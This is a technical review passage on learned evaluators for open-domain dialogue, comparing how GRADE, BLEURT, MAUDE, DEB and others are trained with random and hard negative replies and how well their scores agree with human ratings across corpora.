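GRADE adds information about topics to BERT's joint reading. A program extracts keywords from the context and the reply and looks them up in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Each keyword becomes a node in a small graph, with a vector that also includes information from neighbouring concepts up to two steps away. The program links every context keyword $i$ to every reply keyword $j$ with the weight

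$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\text{number of steps from } i \text{ to } j \text{ in ConceptNet}}$$

GRADE gives more weight to pairs of words that are fewer steps apart. If "movie" and "film" are one step apart and "movie" and "printer" are four, the first pair gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.25. A graph network uses these weights to pass information along the links between words, then averages the nodes into one vector. GRADE joins this vector to BERT's vector for the context and the reply, and three further layers turn the result into a score.

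The graph can't help with a reply like "Fine by me", which has no topic keywords. The paper shows one such reply that GRADE scored badly and suggests that the lack of keywords was the cause.

In an ablation test, the researchers removed one component of GRADE at a time. On DailyDialog, the full model's correlation was 0.281, averaged over five training runs, two chatbots and both correlation measures. Removing the graph, the most elaborate part of the design, lowered it to 0.254. Keeping the graph but using random negatives, instead of negatives chosen to resemble the real reply, lowered it to 0.215. The choice of negatives therefore mattered more than the graph.

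None of these papers compares joint reading with separate encoding while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much joint reading itself improves an evaluator.

### How BLEURT works

BLEURT also uses BERT to encode two texts together, but the two texts are a reference and a candidate. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) designed it for generated text in general and trained it mainly on translation. The training has three stages, starting with BERT's ordinary pretraining.

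The second stage uses artificial sentence pairs. Sellam and colleagues made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They hid some words and let BERT fill the gaps, translated passages into another language and back, and deleted words at random. Each original serves as a reference and each altered version as a candidate.

No person rates these pairs. Programs label them instead, and BERT learns to predict the labels from the two texts. There are nine prediction tasks:

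- three similarity scores: BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which matches words by their BERT vectors
- four estimates of how likely one text is as a back-translation of the other, using French and German in both directions
- whether the original implies the altered version, contradicts it or does neither
- whether back-translation or gap-filling produced the altered version

The training loss is a weighted sum of the errors on all nine.

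The third stage fits the model to human ratings. BERT produces a vector $v$ for the pair, a linear layer converts it into a predicted rating, and training minimises the squared difference from the human rating $y$:

$$\hat{y} = Wv + b \qquad\qquad \ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2$$

The ratings come from an annual competition for translation metrics. There were 5,360 for the 2017 test. The second stage raised average agreement with people on that test, measured by Kendall's tau (another rank correlation), from 0.598 to 0.625.

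The artificial pairs helped far more when the training and test data differed. Sellam and colleagues kept mostly poor translations for training and mostly good ones for testing, to imitate using an evaluator on later systems than those it was trained on. Without the second stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at a moderate imbalance and below BLEU at a somewhat stronger one. With the second stage, it fell below them only at the most extreme setting, where 12% of the training ratings remained.

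### What BLEURT measures on dialogue

BLEURT compares a reply with a human reference by meaning rather than by shared words, but like BLEU it does not use the conversation and gives low scores to good replies that differ from the reference. Its correlation with ratings of chatbot replies therefore shows how well similarity to one human reply predicts quality. A reference-free evaluator has to use the context to score whether the reply fits.

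Yeh and colleagues found that BLEURT's turn-level Pearson correlations were 0.07 to 0.22 on five dialogue test sets and 0.33 on Twitter replies. GRADE reached only 0.12 on the Twitter replies, but ROUGE also reached 0.33, so BLEURT's training explains little of its result there. The *GRADE* paper reports nearly equal average correlations on DailyDialog, 0.28 for BLEURT and 0.29 for GRADE.

Some of BLEURT's known faults also have different consequences in conversation. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, give an example in which BLEURT-20, a later version, gives a score of 0.67 to a paraphrase that negates the reference. They trained a variant that penalises negation much more heavily. This is clearly an improvement for translation, where a stray "not" reverses the meaning. In conversation, "I'd love to"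 and "I'd rather not" can be equally good answers to an invitation, and the variant would penalise whichever differs from the reference.

### The same recipe without a reference

BLEURT's training method can be adapted to evaluate dialogue without a reference. The evaluator would keep the two later stages, self-supervised training followed by regression on human ratings, but take the context as input instead of the reference. The RoBERTa evaluator of Zhao and colleagues fits this description, although they developed it from RUBER and do not present it as an adaptation of BLEURT.

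| | BLEURT | RoBERTa evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Texts it reads | Reference and candidate | Context and reply |
| Self-supervised training | Altered Wikipedia passages with automatic labels | Real and random next lines from DailyDialog |
| Human ratings | Thousands of rated translations | 720 rated chatbot and human replies |
| Needs a reference to score | Yes | No |

RoBERTa reads the context $c$ and the reply $r$ together. A small network with a sigmoid at the end converts the resulting vector into a number from 0 to 1, which is then rescaled to the raters' range of 1 to 5:

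$$\text{score} = 4 \cdot \text{MLP}\big(\text{RoBERTa}([c; r])\big) + 1$$

Zhao and colleagues call the two-step training semi-supervised because only the second step uses ratings. Both steps adjust the weights of RoBERTa and the small network.

The researchers took 100 contexts from DailyDialog's test dialogues and assembled 20 replies to each. One was the real next line, one was a random line from another dialogue, and the other 18 came from six chatbots, each using three decoding methods. The researchers collected appropriateness ratings for 900 of these replies, with four crowdworkers rating each one. They used 720 of the rated replies for training, 90 for validation and 90 for testing.

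On the 90 test replies, the evaluator had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 and a Spearman correlation of 0.66. RUBER had 0.37 and 0.31. Fitting RUBER to the same 720 ratings raised these to 0.45 and 0.41, and removing its referenced half lowered them slightly, to 0.43 and 0.39. The largest gain came with the switch from RUBER's recurrent networks to RoBERTa. That switch also replaced separate encoding with joint reading, so pretraining may not account for the whole gain. The paper includes no RoBERTa evaluator that skips the next-sentence step, so the value of that step is unknown.

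Few ratings were necessary. With only about 100, the evaluator came close to its performance with all 720. ADEM had used 2,872.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 0.64:

- **Sample size.** With 90 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.75.
- **Easy items.** The pool of replies included real next lines and random ones, which are easy to tell apart. Excluding the real lines lowered the Pearson correlation only to 0.62, but the paper has no result without the random ones.
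- **Filtered ratings.** The raters' agreement was poor at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then discarded 895 of the 3,600 ratings as outliers, and alpha rose to 0.82. Removing the ratings that disagree most will always raise agreement, so the higher figure says little about how reliable the raters were.
- **Shared contexts.** The 13 real next lines in the test set must belong to 13 different contexts. If the researchers had assigned whole dialogues to the test set, it would probably have covered only about ten. Some test contexts therefore probably appeared in training with other replies.

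### From DailyDialog to PersonaChat and back

Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure to collect ratings for 900 replies from a second corpus, PersonaChat, and tested each evaluator on both corpora. Testing on the second corpus removes the concern about shared contexts.

| Training corpus | Test corpus | RoBERTa evaluator, Pearson | Spearman | RUBER, Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
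| DailyDialog | DailyDialog | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PersonaChat | DailyDialog | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| PersonaChat | PersonaChat | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| DailyDialog | PersonaChat | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The evaluator trained on DailyDialog did better on PersonaChat than on DailyDialog, apparently because the PersonaChat test set is easier. The fair comparison is with the evaluator trained on PersonaChat, which reached a Pearson correlation of 0.75 on the same replies. By this measure, moving to a new corpus lowered the correlation by 0.06 in one direction and 0.14 in the other. RUBER's correlation fell by 0.46 and 0.31, and it hardly worked on the new corpus.

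These results are encouraging for the RoBERTa evaluator, but they don't show why it transfers better. It differs from RUBER in both its pretrained network and its training on human ratings, and the table has no evaluator with just one of these advantages. The test is also narrow, because the corpus was the main thing that changed. Raters answered the same question about both corpora, and replies were collected the same way. Yeh and colleagues did not include the RoBERTa evaluator in their comparison. Including it would have shown how it does on test sets built by other researchers.

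### Fine-tuning BLEURT itself

In *An Automatic Evaluation Method for Open-domain Dialogue Based on BLEURT* (2022), Wu and Lee trained BLEURT-20 further on rated dialogue. They used 1,000 posts from a Taiwanese gossip forum, each with its real reply and a reply generated by the language model GPT-2. Ten people rated the replies on a four-point scale that combined relevance with fluency and politeness. They then counted how often BLEURT gave a higher score to the reply that the raters had also rated higher.

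Agreement rose from 54.1%, little better than chance, to 92.2% after the additional training. The second figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether the test pairs were separate from the training pairs. It also doesn't explain how a post and a reply fit BLEURT's reference and candidate inputs. Across runs that differed only in length, agreement varied erratically between 43% and 91%, so picking the best run afterwards would inflate the result.

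A second test used 200 replies that members of the research team wrote and considered better than the others. The fine-tuned model preferred them to GPT-2's replies in 67.5% of cases, up from 57.5% for the original BLEURT-20. This gain is much smaller than the rise from 54.1% to 92.2%, but it is probably a better guide to how the model handles replies it was not trained on.

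## Which wrong replies the evaluator learns from

The ideal classifier's score depends on how often a reply follows a context in real dialogues, which the corpus determines, and how often it appears as a negative, which developers choose. Tao and colleagues trained RUBER with only random replies as negatives. Later researchers also used scrambled, machine-generated, edited and deliberately misleading replies, mainly because random ones are easy to reject.

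### Seven kinds of wrong reply

Here is one invented negative of each kind for John's suggestion of a movie. The real reply is still "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!"

| Kind of negative | Example | What an evaluator can learn | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The printer is out of paper. | A reply should be on topic | Accept anything about movies |
| Word-shuffled | Turing out sure! Is film oh the about heard! | Word order matters | Ignore the context |
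| Word-dropped | Oh! Heard film Turing out! | Missing words are a fault | Ignore the context |
| Repeated | Oh oh sure! Heard the film film is out out! | Repetition is a fault | Look only for doubled words |
| Machine-generated, for another context | I am a teacher. I love my job. | Stock chatbot lines often don't fit | Recognise one chatbot's style |
| Edited from the real reply | Oh sure! Heard the shop about Turing is closed! | Individual words must suit the context | Look for awkward joins |
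| Human-written to mislead | I bought a movie poster in March. | Shared words are not enough | Treat shared words as a bad sign |

A program could reject the shuffled, dropped and repeated versions without reading John's line, so an evaluator trained only on these need not use the context. Random negatives are fluent, so the evaluator has to use the context to reject them, but a rough check of the topic is nearly always enough. To make that check insufficient, researchers use hard negatives, which are wrong replies made or chosen to resemble right ones. The edited reply and the human-written one are both hard negatives.

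### How the choice changes the ideal score

Hard negatives depend on the context, so the probability of drawing a reply as a negative changes from $q(r)$ to $q(r|c)$. With that change, the ideal score is still $p/(p + kq)$. The next table gives this score for three replies to John, using invented probabilities and $k=1$. "Sure, which film?" is a good reply that a program that makes hard negatives sometimes produces by accident.

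| Reply | $p(r \mid c)$ | $q$, random | $q$, hard | Score, random only | Score, half and half | Score, hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I bought a movie poster in March. | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Sure, which film? | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| The printer is out of paper. | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The poster reply makes no sense as an answer, but people mention movie posters more often when talking about movies than elsewhere. An evaluator trained with only random negatives therefore gives the reply a score of 0.91. Adding hard negatives fixes this but also lowers the good reply's score, because that reply is sometimes mislabelled.

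If the evaluator trains only on hard negatives, the printer reply never appears as a negative, so training never directly lowers its score. A real network wouldn't necessarily give it 1.00, but the score would depend on what the network had learned from other replies.

### MAUDE trained on one kind at a time

Sinha and colleagues trained MAUDE on six kinds of wrong reply. Three were the real reply with its words shuffled, dropped or repeated. The other three were fluent but had the wrong meaning: random utterances, replies that a chatbot generated for other contexts, and back-translated paraphrases of other replies. They also used paraphrases of the real reply as extra correct examples.

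They then trained one version on the scrambled text alone and another on the meaning-level negatives alone. These are the average scores on PersonaChat:

| Reply to be scored | Trained on scrambled text | Trained on meaning-level negatives | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Random utterance | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot reply to another context | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
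| Real reply, words dropped | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Real reply, words shuffled | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Real reply, words repeated | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

After training on scrambled text, MAUDE gave random utterances a score of 0.97, almost as high as real replies. After training on meaning-level negatives, it scored real replies only 0.059 higher on average than replies with missing words. The simpler evaluator without a recurrent network over the turns even scored replies with missing words higher than complete ones, at 0.80 against 0.75.

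Sinha and colleagues conclude that training on both types of negative works best overall. Only the version trained on both has a sizeable gap for every negative in the table, although each gap is larger in the version trained only on that type. For random utterances, for example, the gap is 0.40 after meaning-level training and 0.29 after training on both.

The ablation measures only how well MAUDE rejects artificial negatives. Sinha and colleagues did not compare the three versions with human ratings, so it is unknown which mixture makes MAUDE agree best with people.

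### Misleading replies written by people

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* has the most thorough test of the topic shortcut. Its dataset, DailyDialog++, has five good replies to every context and five adversarial negatives for 11,429 of the contexts. Annotators wrote the negatives by picking words from the context and using them, or related words, in a reply that doesn't fit. In one conversation, a speaker says that push-ups are "a piece of cake", and an adversarial negative is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" Two other annotators checked each negative and removed or rewrote borderline cases, and another person made a final check.

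The same researchers built an evaluator called DEB (Dialog Evaluation using BERT), which reads the context and the reply jointly. They trained BERT further on a set of 727 million Reddit conversations, holding out a tenth for testing. In this stage, DEB learned to predict hidden words and to tell real replies from an equal number of random ones. They then fine-tuned it on DailyDialog++.

The table compares DEB with BERT-RUBER's unreferenced half. Each test contains as many good replies as negatives, so guessing gives 50%.

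| Evaluator | Negatives in fine-tuning | Accuracy against random negatives | Accuracy against adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | Random | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| BERT-RUBER | Adversarial | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| BERT-RUBER | Both | 73.9% | 86.6% |
| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Training on large amounts of Reddit data did little to remove the shortcut. Before fine-tuning, it had raised accuracy against random negatives from 72.7% to 84.2%, but against adversarial negatives only from 58.1% to 59.8%. DEB also learned little about word order from random negatives. It accepted 88% of good replies and 60% of the same replies with their words reversed.

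BERT-RUBER's drop to 60.5% after training only on adversarial negatives is an instance of the problem in the invented printer example. DEB avoided most of this drop, probably because it had already learned from hundreds of millions of random negatives.

Adding only 1% of the adversarial examples to DEB's training data, five for each of about 100 contexts, raised the share of adversarial negatives that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%. It also made DEB slightly worse at accepting good replies.

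It is less clear what DEB learned from the adversarial negatives. After training on both kinds, it classified them more accurately than the random ones, which is surprising if they are really harder. This may be because the negatives that annotators wrote contain recognisable patterns. The annotators deliberately reused words from the context, and their negatives average 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the good replies. An evaluator could exploit both patterns without learning what makes a reply wrong.

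DEB's scores also agreed fairly well with human ratings. On 500 replies from five chatbots, the Pearson correlation was 0.44 and the Spearman correlation was 0.52. Without the Reddit training, these fell to 0.36 and 0.30. However, the version tested was trained on random negatives only. The paper has no human-rating results for the version trained on adversarial negatives, so that version's large gains against such negatives don't show that training on them made DEB better at evaluating chatbots.

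### Making hard negatives without annotators

Few corpora have hand-written replies like those in DailyDialog++. *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls training on several good and bad replies per context impractical because of the cost, and its own evaluator still learned from random negatives. Other researchers have tried to select, edit or generate replies automatically.

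**Selecting similar replies.** Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *PONE*, draw $h$ random replies from the corpus and favour those that resemble the real one. They average BERT's word vectors into one vector per reply and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors. With $v_r$ for the real reply and $v_i$ for candidate $i$, the probability of choosing that candidate is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\cos(v_r,\,v_i)/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{h} e^{\cos(v_r,\,v_j)/t}}$$

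The temperature $t$ controls how strongly the method favours similar candidates. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.8 when $t$ is 0.1, and 7.4 times as likely when $t$ is 0.05. Lan and colleagues got the best results with $t$ between these two values. For the real reply "I'm an engineer at IBM", the method picked "I used to work as a teacher" as a wrong reply.

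PONE also adds good replies to the training data. A text generator writes five extra replies to each context, and a filter removes the bad ones. Filtering works by training the evaluator on all the data, using it to relabel the extra replies, and repeating both steps until the labels stop changing.

**Editing the real reply.** Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Negative Samples by Manipulating Golden Responses for Unsupervised Learning*, replace the words that depend most on the context. To find them, they hide each word $x_i$ in turn and have BERT estimate its probability with and without the context $c$. Writing $r_{/i}$ for the reply with that word hidden, the word's score is

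$$\log P(x_i \mid c, r_{/i}) - \log P(x_i \mid r_{/i})$$

The method scores each word by its pointwise mutual information with the context, given the rest of the reply. It selects every word that scores above 0.5, which means that the context makes the word at least 1.65 times as likely. On average, it selects 27% of the words. BERT then replaces them without seeing the context. In the paper's example, "What's wrong with heading out with Mark for vacation?" becomes "What's wrong? Go out with Mark for dinner." About 5% of replies have no word above the threshold and yield no negative.

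In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) listed the errors they found in on-topic but wrong replies, such as wrong names or times, contradictions, and lines that belong to the other speaker. They then designed two methods to produce such errors.

The mask-and-fill method makes wrong replies from the real reply, a line of the context or a retrieved reply. It hides random stretches of the text, and a version of GPT-2 fills them in to suit a different conversation. For a question about a hotel stay, the result was "I enjoyed at lot at the marriage." To avoid producing good replies by accident, the method bans the original words, makes closely related ones much less likely, and discards results with too few changes.

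The keyword-guided method generates a reply from scratch. It takes one to three keywords from the correct context and has GPT-2 use them in a reply to a random context. After "How long did it take you to get your license?", it produced "We will bring our license and documents." One variant, Key-sem, replaces about half of the keywords with related words, so the reply shares the correct context's topic but not always its vocabulary.

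**Asking a language model.** *SLIDE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write five good replies and five adversarial negatives for each context it used from PersonaChat and TopicalChat. The prompt repeats the instructions for DailyDialog++ and adds examples. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop in which a language model checks each reply and GPT-4 tries again if the reply fails. Generation cost about $1,000. In a conversation about the movie Black Panther, one speaker calls it one of the best of 2018, and a negative begins "One of the best pizzas I had was in 2018".

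Human annotators checked 1,200 of the generated replies and approved over 98%. According to the papers, the annotators found the replies "appropriate" to their contexts. A negative reply should be inappropriate, so they were presumably checking whether each reply matched its label. A small classifier trained on DailyDialog++ agreed with the labels for 83% of the PersonaChat replies and 85% of the TopicalChat ones, compared with 88% on DailyDialog++ itself. GPT-4's negatives are therefore probably much like the human-written ones.

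### Do harder negatives improve agreement with people?

Gupta and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training the same BERT evaluator on DailyDialog++ with different kinds of negatives. For each context, they added five negatives of the chosen kind to five random ones. They tested each version on the human-written adversarial negatives and on 1,500 human-rated replies. For five of the methods of producing negatives, annotators also checked 500 negatives and counted those that actually suited their context.

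| Negatives added to the random ones | Accuracy, adversarial test | Pearson correlation with ratings | Spearman correlation with ratings | Suitable replies among 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 5 |
| Chosen for similarity to the real reply | 79% | 0.30 | 0.32 | not counted |
| Retrieved by words shared with the context | 84% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 10 |
| Real reply with names, numbers or pronouns swapped, or negated | 77% | 0.32 | 0.39 | not counted |
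| Mask-and-fill | 87% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 3 |
| Keyword-guided (Key-sem) | 87% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Human-written | 91% | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2 |

Hard negatives improved agreement with people, but much less than they improved accuracy on the adversarial test. Human-written negatives raised accuracy by 13 percentage points and the Pearson correlation by only 0.05. Part of the accuracy gain comes from training and testing on replies written under the same instructions.

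The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Swapping details in the real reply gave the worst accuracy on the adversarial test but the second-best Spearman correlation with human ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that chatbots make the factual slips and contradictions this method imitates, and that human-written negatives contain fewer of them. If so, the best negatives resemble the mistakes of the chatbots under test and need not be the hardest.

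Key-sem's lead over human-written negatives is less certain. With 1,500 ratings, the 95% confidence interval around each correlation is about ±0.04. The human-written negatives also covered only 9,259 of the 16,900 training contexts, while a program can generate negatives for all of them.

Park and colleagues found a gain of similar size. They trained on DailyDialog and tested against the ratings collected by Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, leaving out the real replies. An evaluator trained with two random negatives per context had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 on DailyDialog and 0.55 on PersonaChat. Replacing one of the two with an edited reply raised these to 0.55 and 0.64. Using a shuffled reply or one with missing words instead brought no clear gain, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.49 on DailyDialog and 0.54 to 0.55 on PersonaChat. MAUDE's ablation shows that an evaluator easily learns to spot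 such damage, but this apparently doesn't help it much in rating these chatbots' replies.

Park and colleagues ran each version with a single random seed, and they chose the threshold of 0.5 from four values because it gave the best correlation with human ratings, so their figures warrant caution. Their word-scoring formula seems to matter only sometimes. When they selected the words at random instead, the result on DailyDialog was 0.54, almost the same as with the full method, but on PersonaChat it fell from 0.64 to 0.57.

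Lan and colleagues report that PONE improves correlation by an average of 13% over BERT-RUBER, but the negatives account for the smaller part of this gain. Across the six combinations of chatbot and corpus in the body of the paper, weighted negatives alone raised the Pearson correlation by 0.02 to 0.10. Extra right answers alone raised it by 0.03 to 0.17, and by more than the negatives in every case. Once the extra answers and the filter were in place, adding weighted negatives changed the correlation by less than 0.03 in five cases, including one decrease. Four of the six tests have only 100 rated replies, so no single difference is strong evidence, but the results suggest that an evaluator may gain more from seeing several right answers to a context than from seeing harder wrong ones.

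The ablation in the *GRADE* paper is more favourable to hard negatives, which mattered more than the graph. Together, these experiments support the claim that hard negatives help, usually by less than 0.1 on ratings of replies from recurrent networks and early language models.

The evidence for negatives written by language models is weaker. In *SLIDE*, the small evaluator alone had Pearson correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 with human ratings on three corpora. However, the rated replies came from the same collections of good replies and adversarial negatives as the training data, not from chatbots, so the high correlations mostly show that the evaluator can separate the two groups. The paper also doesn't compare the evaluator with a version trained on random negatives. In *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024), DEB and an evaluator using mask-and-fill agreed with human ratings better than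 USR did, but this test also used a set of adversarial negatives.

Human-written negatives may also no longer be hard for large models. GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of those in DailyDialog++, though it also rejected about a fifth of the good replies.

### When a negative is a good reply

Some negatives do suit their context. To see how common these false negatives are among random replies, the DailyDialog++ researchers had annotators check 500 of them, and the annotators confirmed 95% as irrelevant. The false-negative rate is probably higher than the remaining 5% in ordinary random sampling, because the researchers had avoided short replies that fit almost anywhere, such as "Fine by me."

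Gupta and colleagues found only 5 suitable replies among 500 random ones, or 1%. The difference may come from how strictly the replies were judged, since people can disagree about whether a vague or surprising reply is acceptable. Either rate is too low to explain the errors of DEB and similar evaluators. If 5% of the negatives in a balanced test have the wrong label, a perfect evaluator still reaches 97.5% accuracy.

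Random false negatives do little damage in training either. A good reply is rarely drawn for a context it suits, so the correct label usually outweighs the wrong one. Hard negatives are riskier because the method targets a specific context. If the method often produces good replies for that context, the evaluator learns to reject what people would say there, as with "Sure, which film?" in the invented example.

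Choosing negatives for their similarity to the real reply is especially risky, because another good answer to the same question is often similar too. In one of PONE's examples, the real reply is "Weather reports say it is going to rain for a week" and the negative is "It may rain again later today", but either would answer a question about the weather. Retrieving negatives by shared words has the same problem, and produced the most false negatives in Gupta and colleagues' count.

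Edited replies can be partly right. Park and colleagues had people rate the real reply, the edited one and a random one for 40 contexts on a scale from 1 to 5. The real replies averaged 4.65, the edited ones 2.51 and the random ones 1.19. Scores for the edited replies varied the most, with a standard deviation of 1.27. One edited answer to a question about someone's family scored 3.25 even though it ended "father, mother, and brother, and father my me". Training gives such replies a label of 0, the same as an unrelated reply, though a label for medium quality might be more accurate.

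The edited replies improved the evaluator despite these flaws, so a negative doesn't have to be entirely wrong to be useful. But how often the negatives are actually good replies does seem to matter. When Park and colleagues let BERT see the context while filling the gaps, the evaluator's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.55 to 0.52 on DailyDialog and from 0.64 to 0.57 on PersonaChat, where random negatives alone had given 0.55. They suspect this was because the new words suited the conversation too well.

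## Transfer to dialogue datasets not used in training

Training an evaluator with negative sampling requires no human ratings, but it does require a corpus of human dialogues similar to those the chatbot will have. A team building a new kind of chatbot may not have one. The team could use an evaluator trained on a different corpus if it worked on the new dialogues without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer.

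### MAUDE on three new corpora

Sinha and colleagues trained MAUDE on the small talk of PersonaChat, then tested it on DailyDialog, Frames and MultiWOZ without using human ratings. They reported the score gap, which is the average score of suitable replies minus that of negatives. The negatives were fluent but had the wrong meaning.

MAUDE's gaps were 0.351 on DailyDialog, 0.207 on Frames and 0.275 on MultiWOZ. RUBER's unreferenced half, trained on the same PersonaChat data, had gaps of 0.11, 0.109 and 0.123 respectively. Sinha and colleagues conclude that evaluators built on BERT generalise much better.

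The raw gaps exaggerate the difference, because RUBER's average scores all lie between 0.06 and 0.26 and so can't be far apart. A small gap can still separate good replies from bad ones if the scores within each group vary little. Dividing by the spread of the scores corrects for this:

$$\text{standardised gap} = \frac{\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the average scores of suitable replies and negatives, and $\sigma_{+}$ and $\sigma_{-}$ are their standard deviations. Sinha and colleagues do not report this measure, so the last column below is calculated from their figures, on the assumption that the ± values they print are standard deviations. The "simpler evaluator" has MAUDE's encoder but no recurrent network over the turns.

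| Corpus | Evaluator | Suitable replies | Negatives | Gap | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | MAUDE | 0.782 ± 0.248 | 0.431 ± 0.300 | 0.351 | 1.28 |
| DailyDialog | Simpler evaluator | 0.885 ± 0.166 | 0.575 ± 0.316 | 0.310 | 1.23 |
| DailyDialog | RUBER | 0.173 ± 0.168 | 0.063 ± 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.81 |
| Frames | MAUDE | 0.661 ± 0.293 | 0.454 ± 0.358 | 0.207 | 0.63 |
| Frames | Simpler evaluator | 0.744 ± 0.203 | 0.538 ± 0.330 | 0.206 | 0.75 |
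| Frames | RUBER | 0.211 ± 0.172 | 0.102 ± 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.75 |
| MultiWOZ | MAUDE | 0.758 ± 0.265 | 0.483 ± 0.345 | 0.275 | 0.89 |
| MultiWOZ | Simpler evaluator | 0.840 ± 0.189 | 0.566 ± 0.333 | 0.274 | 1.01 |
| MultiWOZ | RUBER | 0.253 ± 0.177 | 0.121 ± 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.81 |

MAUDE keeps a clear lead over RUBER on DailyDialog, which is small talk like PersonaChat. Its lead disappears on Frames and is slight on MultiWOZ. The MultiWOZ lead may be even smaller than the table shows, because RUBER's two averages there differ by 0.132 rather than the printed 0.123, which would give RUBER a standardised gap of 0.87.

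The simpler evaluator did better than MAUDE on both booking corpora, even though MAUDE's recurrent network should help most with bookings. The network was trained on small talk, so it may have learned how small talk progresses rather than how bookings do.

A cutoff chosen on one corpus can also fail on another. MAUDE gave suitable replies in Frames an average score of 0.66, close to the 0.62 average it gave random utterances in PersonaChat. A developer who used PersonaChat to choose a passing score of 0.75 would reject a large share of the good replies in Frames.

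### Twenty-three metrics on ten rated test sets

MAUDE was trained to tell suitable replies from negatives, but a chatbot's replies are rarely as wrong as a random line. Yeh and colleagues instead compared evaluators with human ratings, running 23 automatic metrics on 10 rated test sets. Six of the sets include the human references that word-overlap metrics need, while the other four can be used only with reference-free evaluators.

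The next table gives turn-level Spearman correlations for five reference-free evaluators on the six datasets with references. USL-H combines three BERT models, which estimate whether a reply is a valid utterance, whether it follows from the context and how likely its wording is. "ns" marks correlations that are not statistically significant.

| Evaluator | Dialogue training data | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic-Dialogues | TopicalChat | Twitter |
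|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.07 (ns) | −0.06 (ns) | 0.08 (ns) | 0.13 |
| USR | TopicalChat | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 (ns) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | DailyDialog | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| DEB | Reddit, DailyDialog++ | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| USL-H | DailyDialog | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.09 (ns) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

MAUDE had its largest score gap on DailyDialog, but its scores for the rated DailyDialog replies did not correlate significantly with the human ratings. A large score gap on a new corpus is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will agree with human ratings on that corpus.

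Yeh and colleagues suggest that evaluators do best on data like their training data. MAUDE's results fit this, since its only sizeable correlations are on PersonaChat and the closely related ConvAI2. USR's results also fit, as it had the highest correlation of all 23 metrics on TopicalChat, apart from combinations of metrics. GRADE's results don't fit, because it was trained on DailyDialog but had a correlation of 0.253 there and 0.571 on ConvAI2, which was not in its training data. USL-H also did far better on PersonaChat than on DailyDialog.

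The comparison includes two more sets of rated DailyDialog replies, collected for the evaluators PredictiveEngage and HolisticEval. These sets make the simple version of the explanation harder to defend.

| Evaluator | *GRADE* ratings | PredictiveEngage ratings | HolisticEval ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | −0.07 (ns) | 0.06 (ns) | 0.36 |
| USR | 0.06 (ns) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GRADE | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
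| DEB | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| USL-H | 0.09 (ns) | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| HolisticEval | 0.02 (ns) | 0.37 | 0.76 |

MAUDE's highest Spearman correlation in the comparison is 0.36, on DailyDialog, a corpus it was not trained on. USR's correlations on the same corpus range from about zero to 0.65 depending on the test set, so saying that an evaluator "works on DailyDialog" means little without naming the test set.

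### Differences between test sets, and tuning to them

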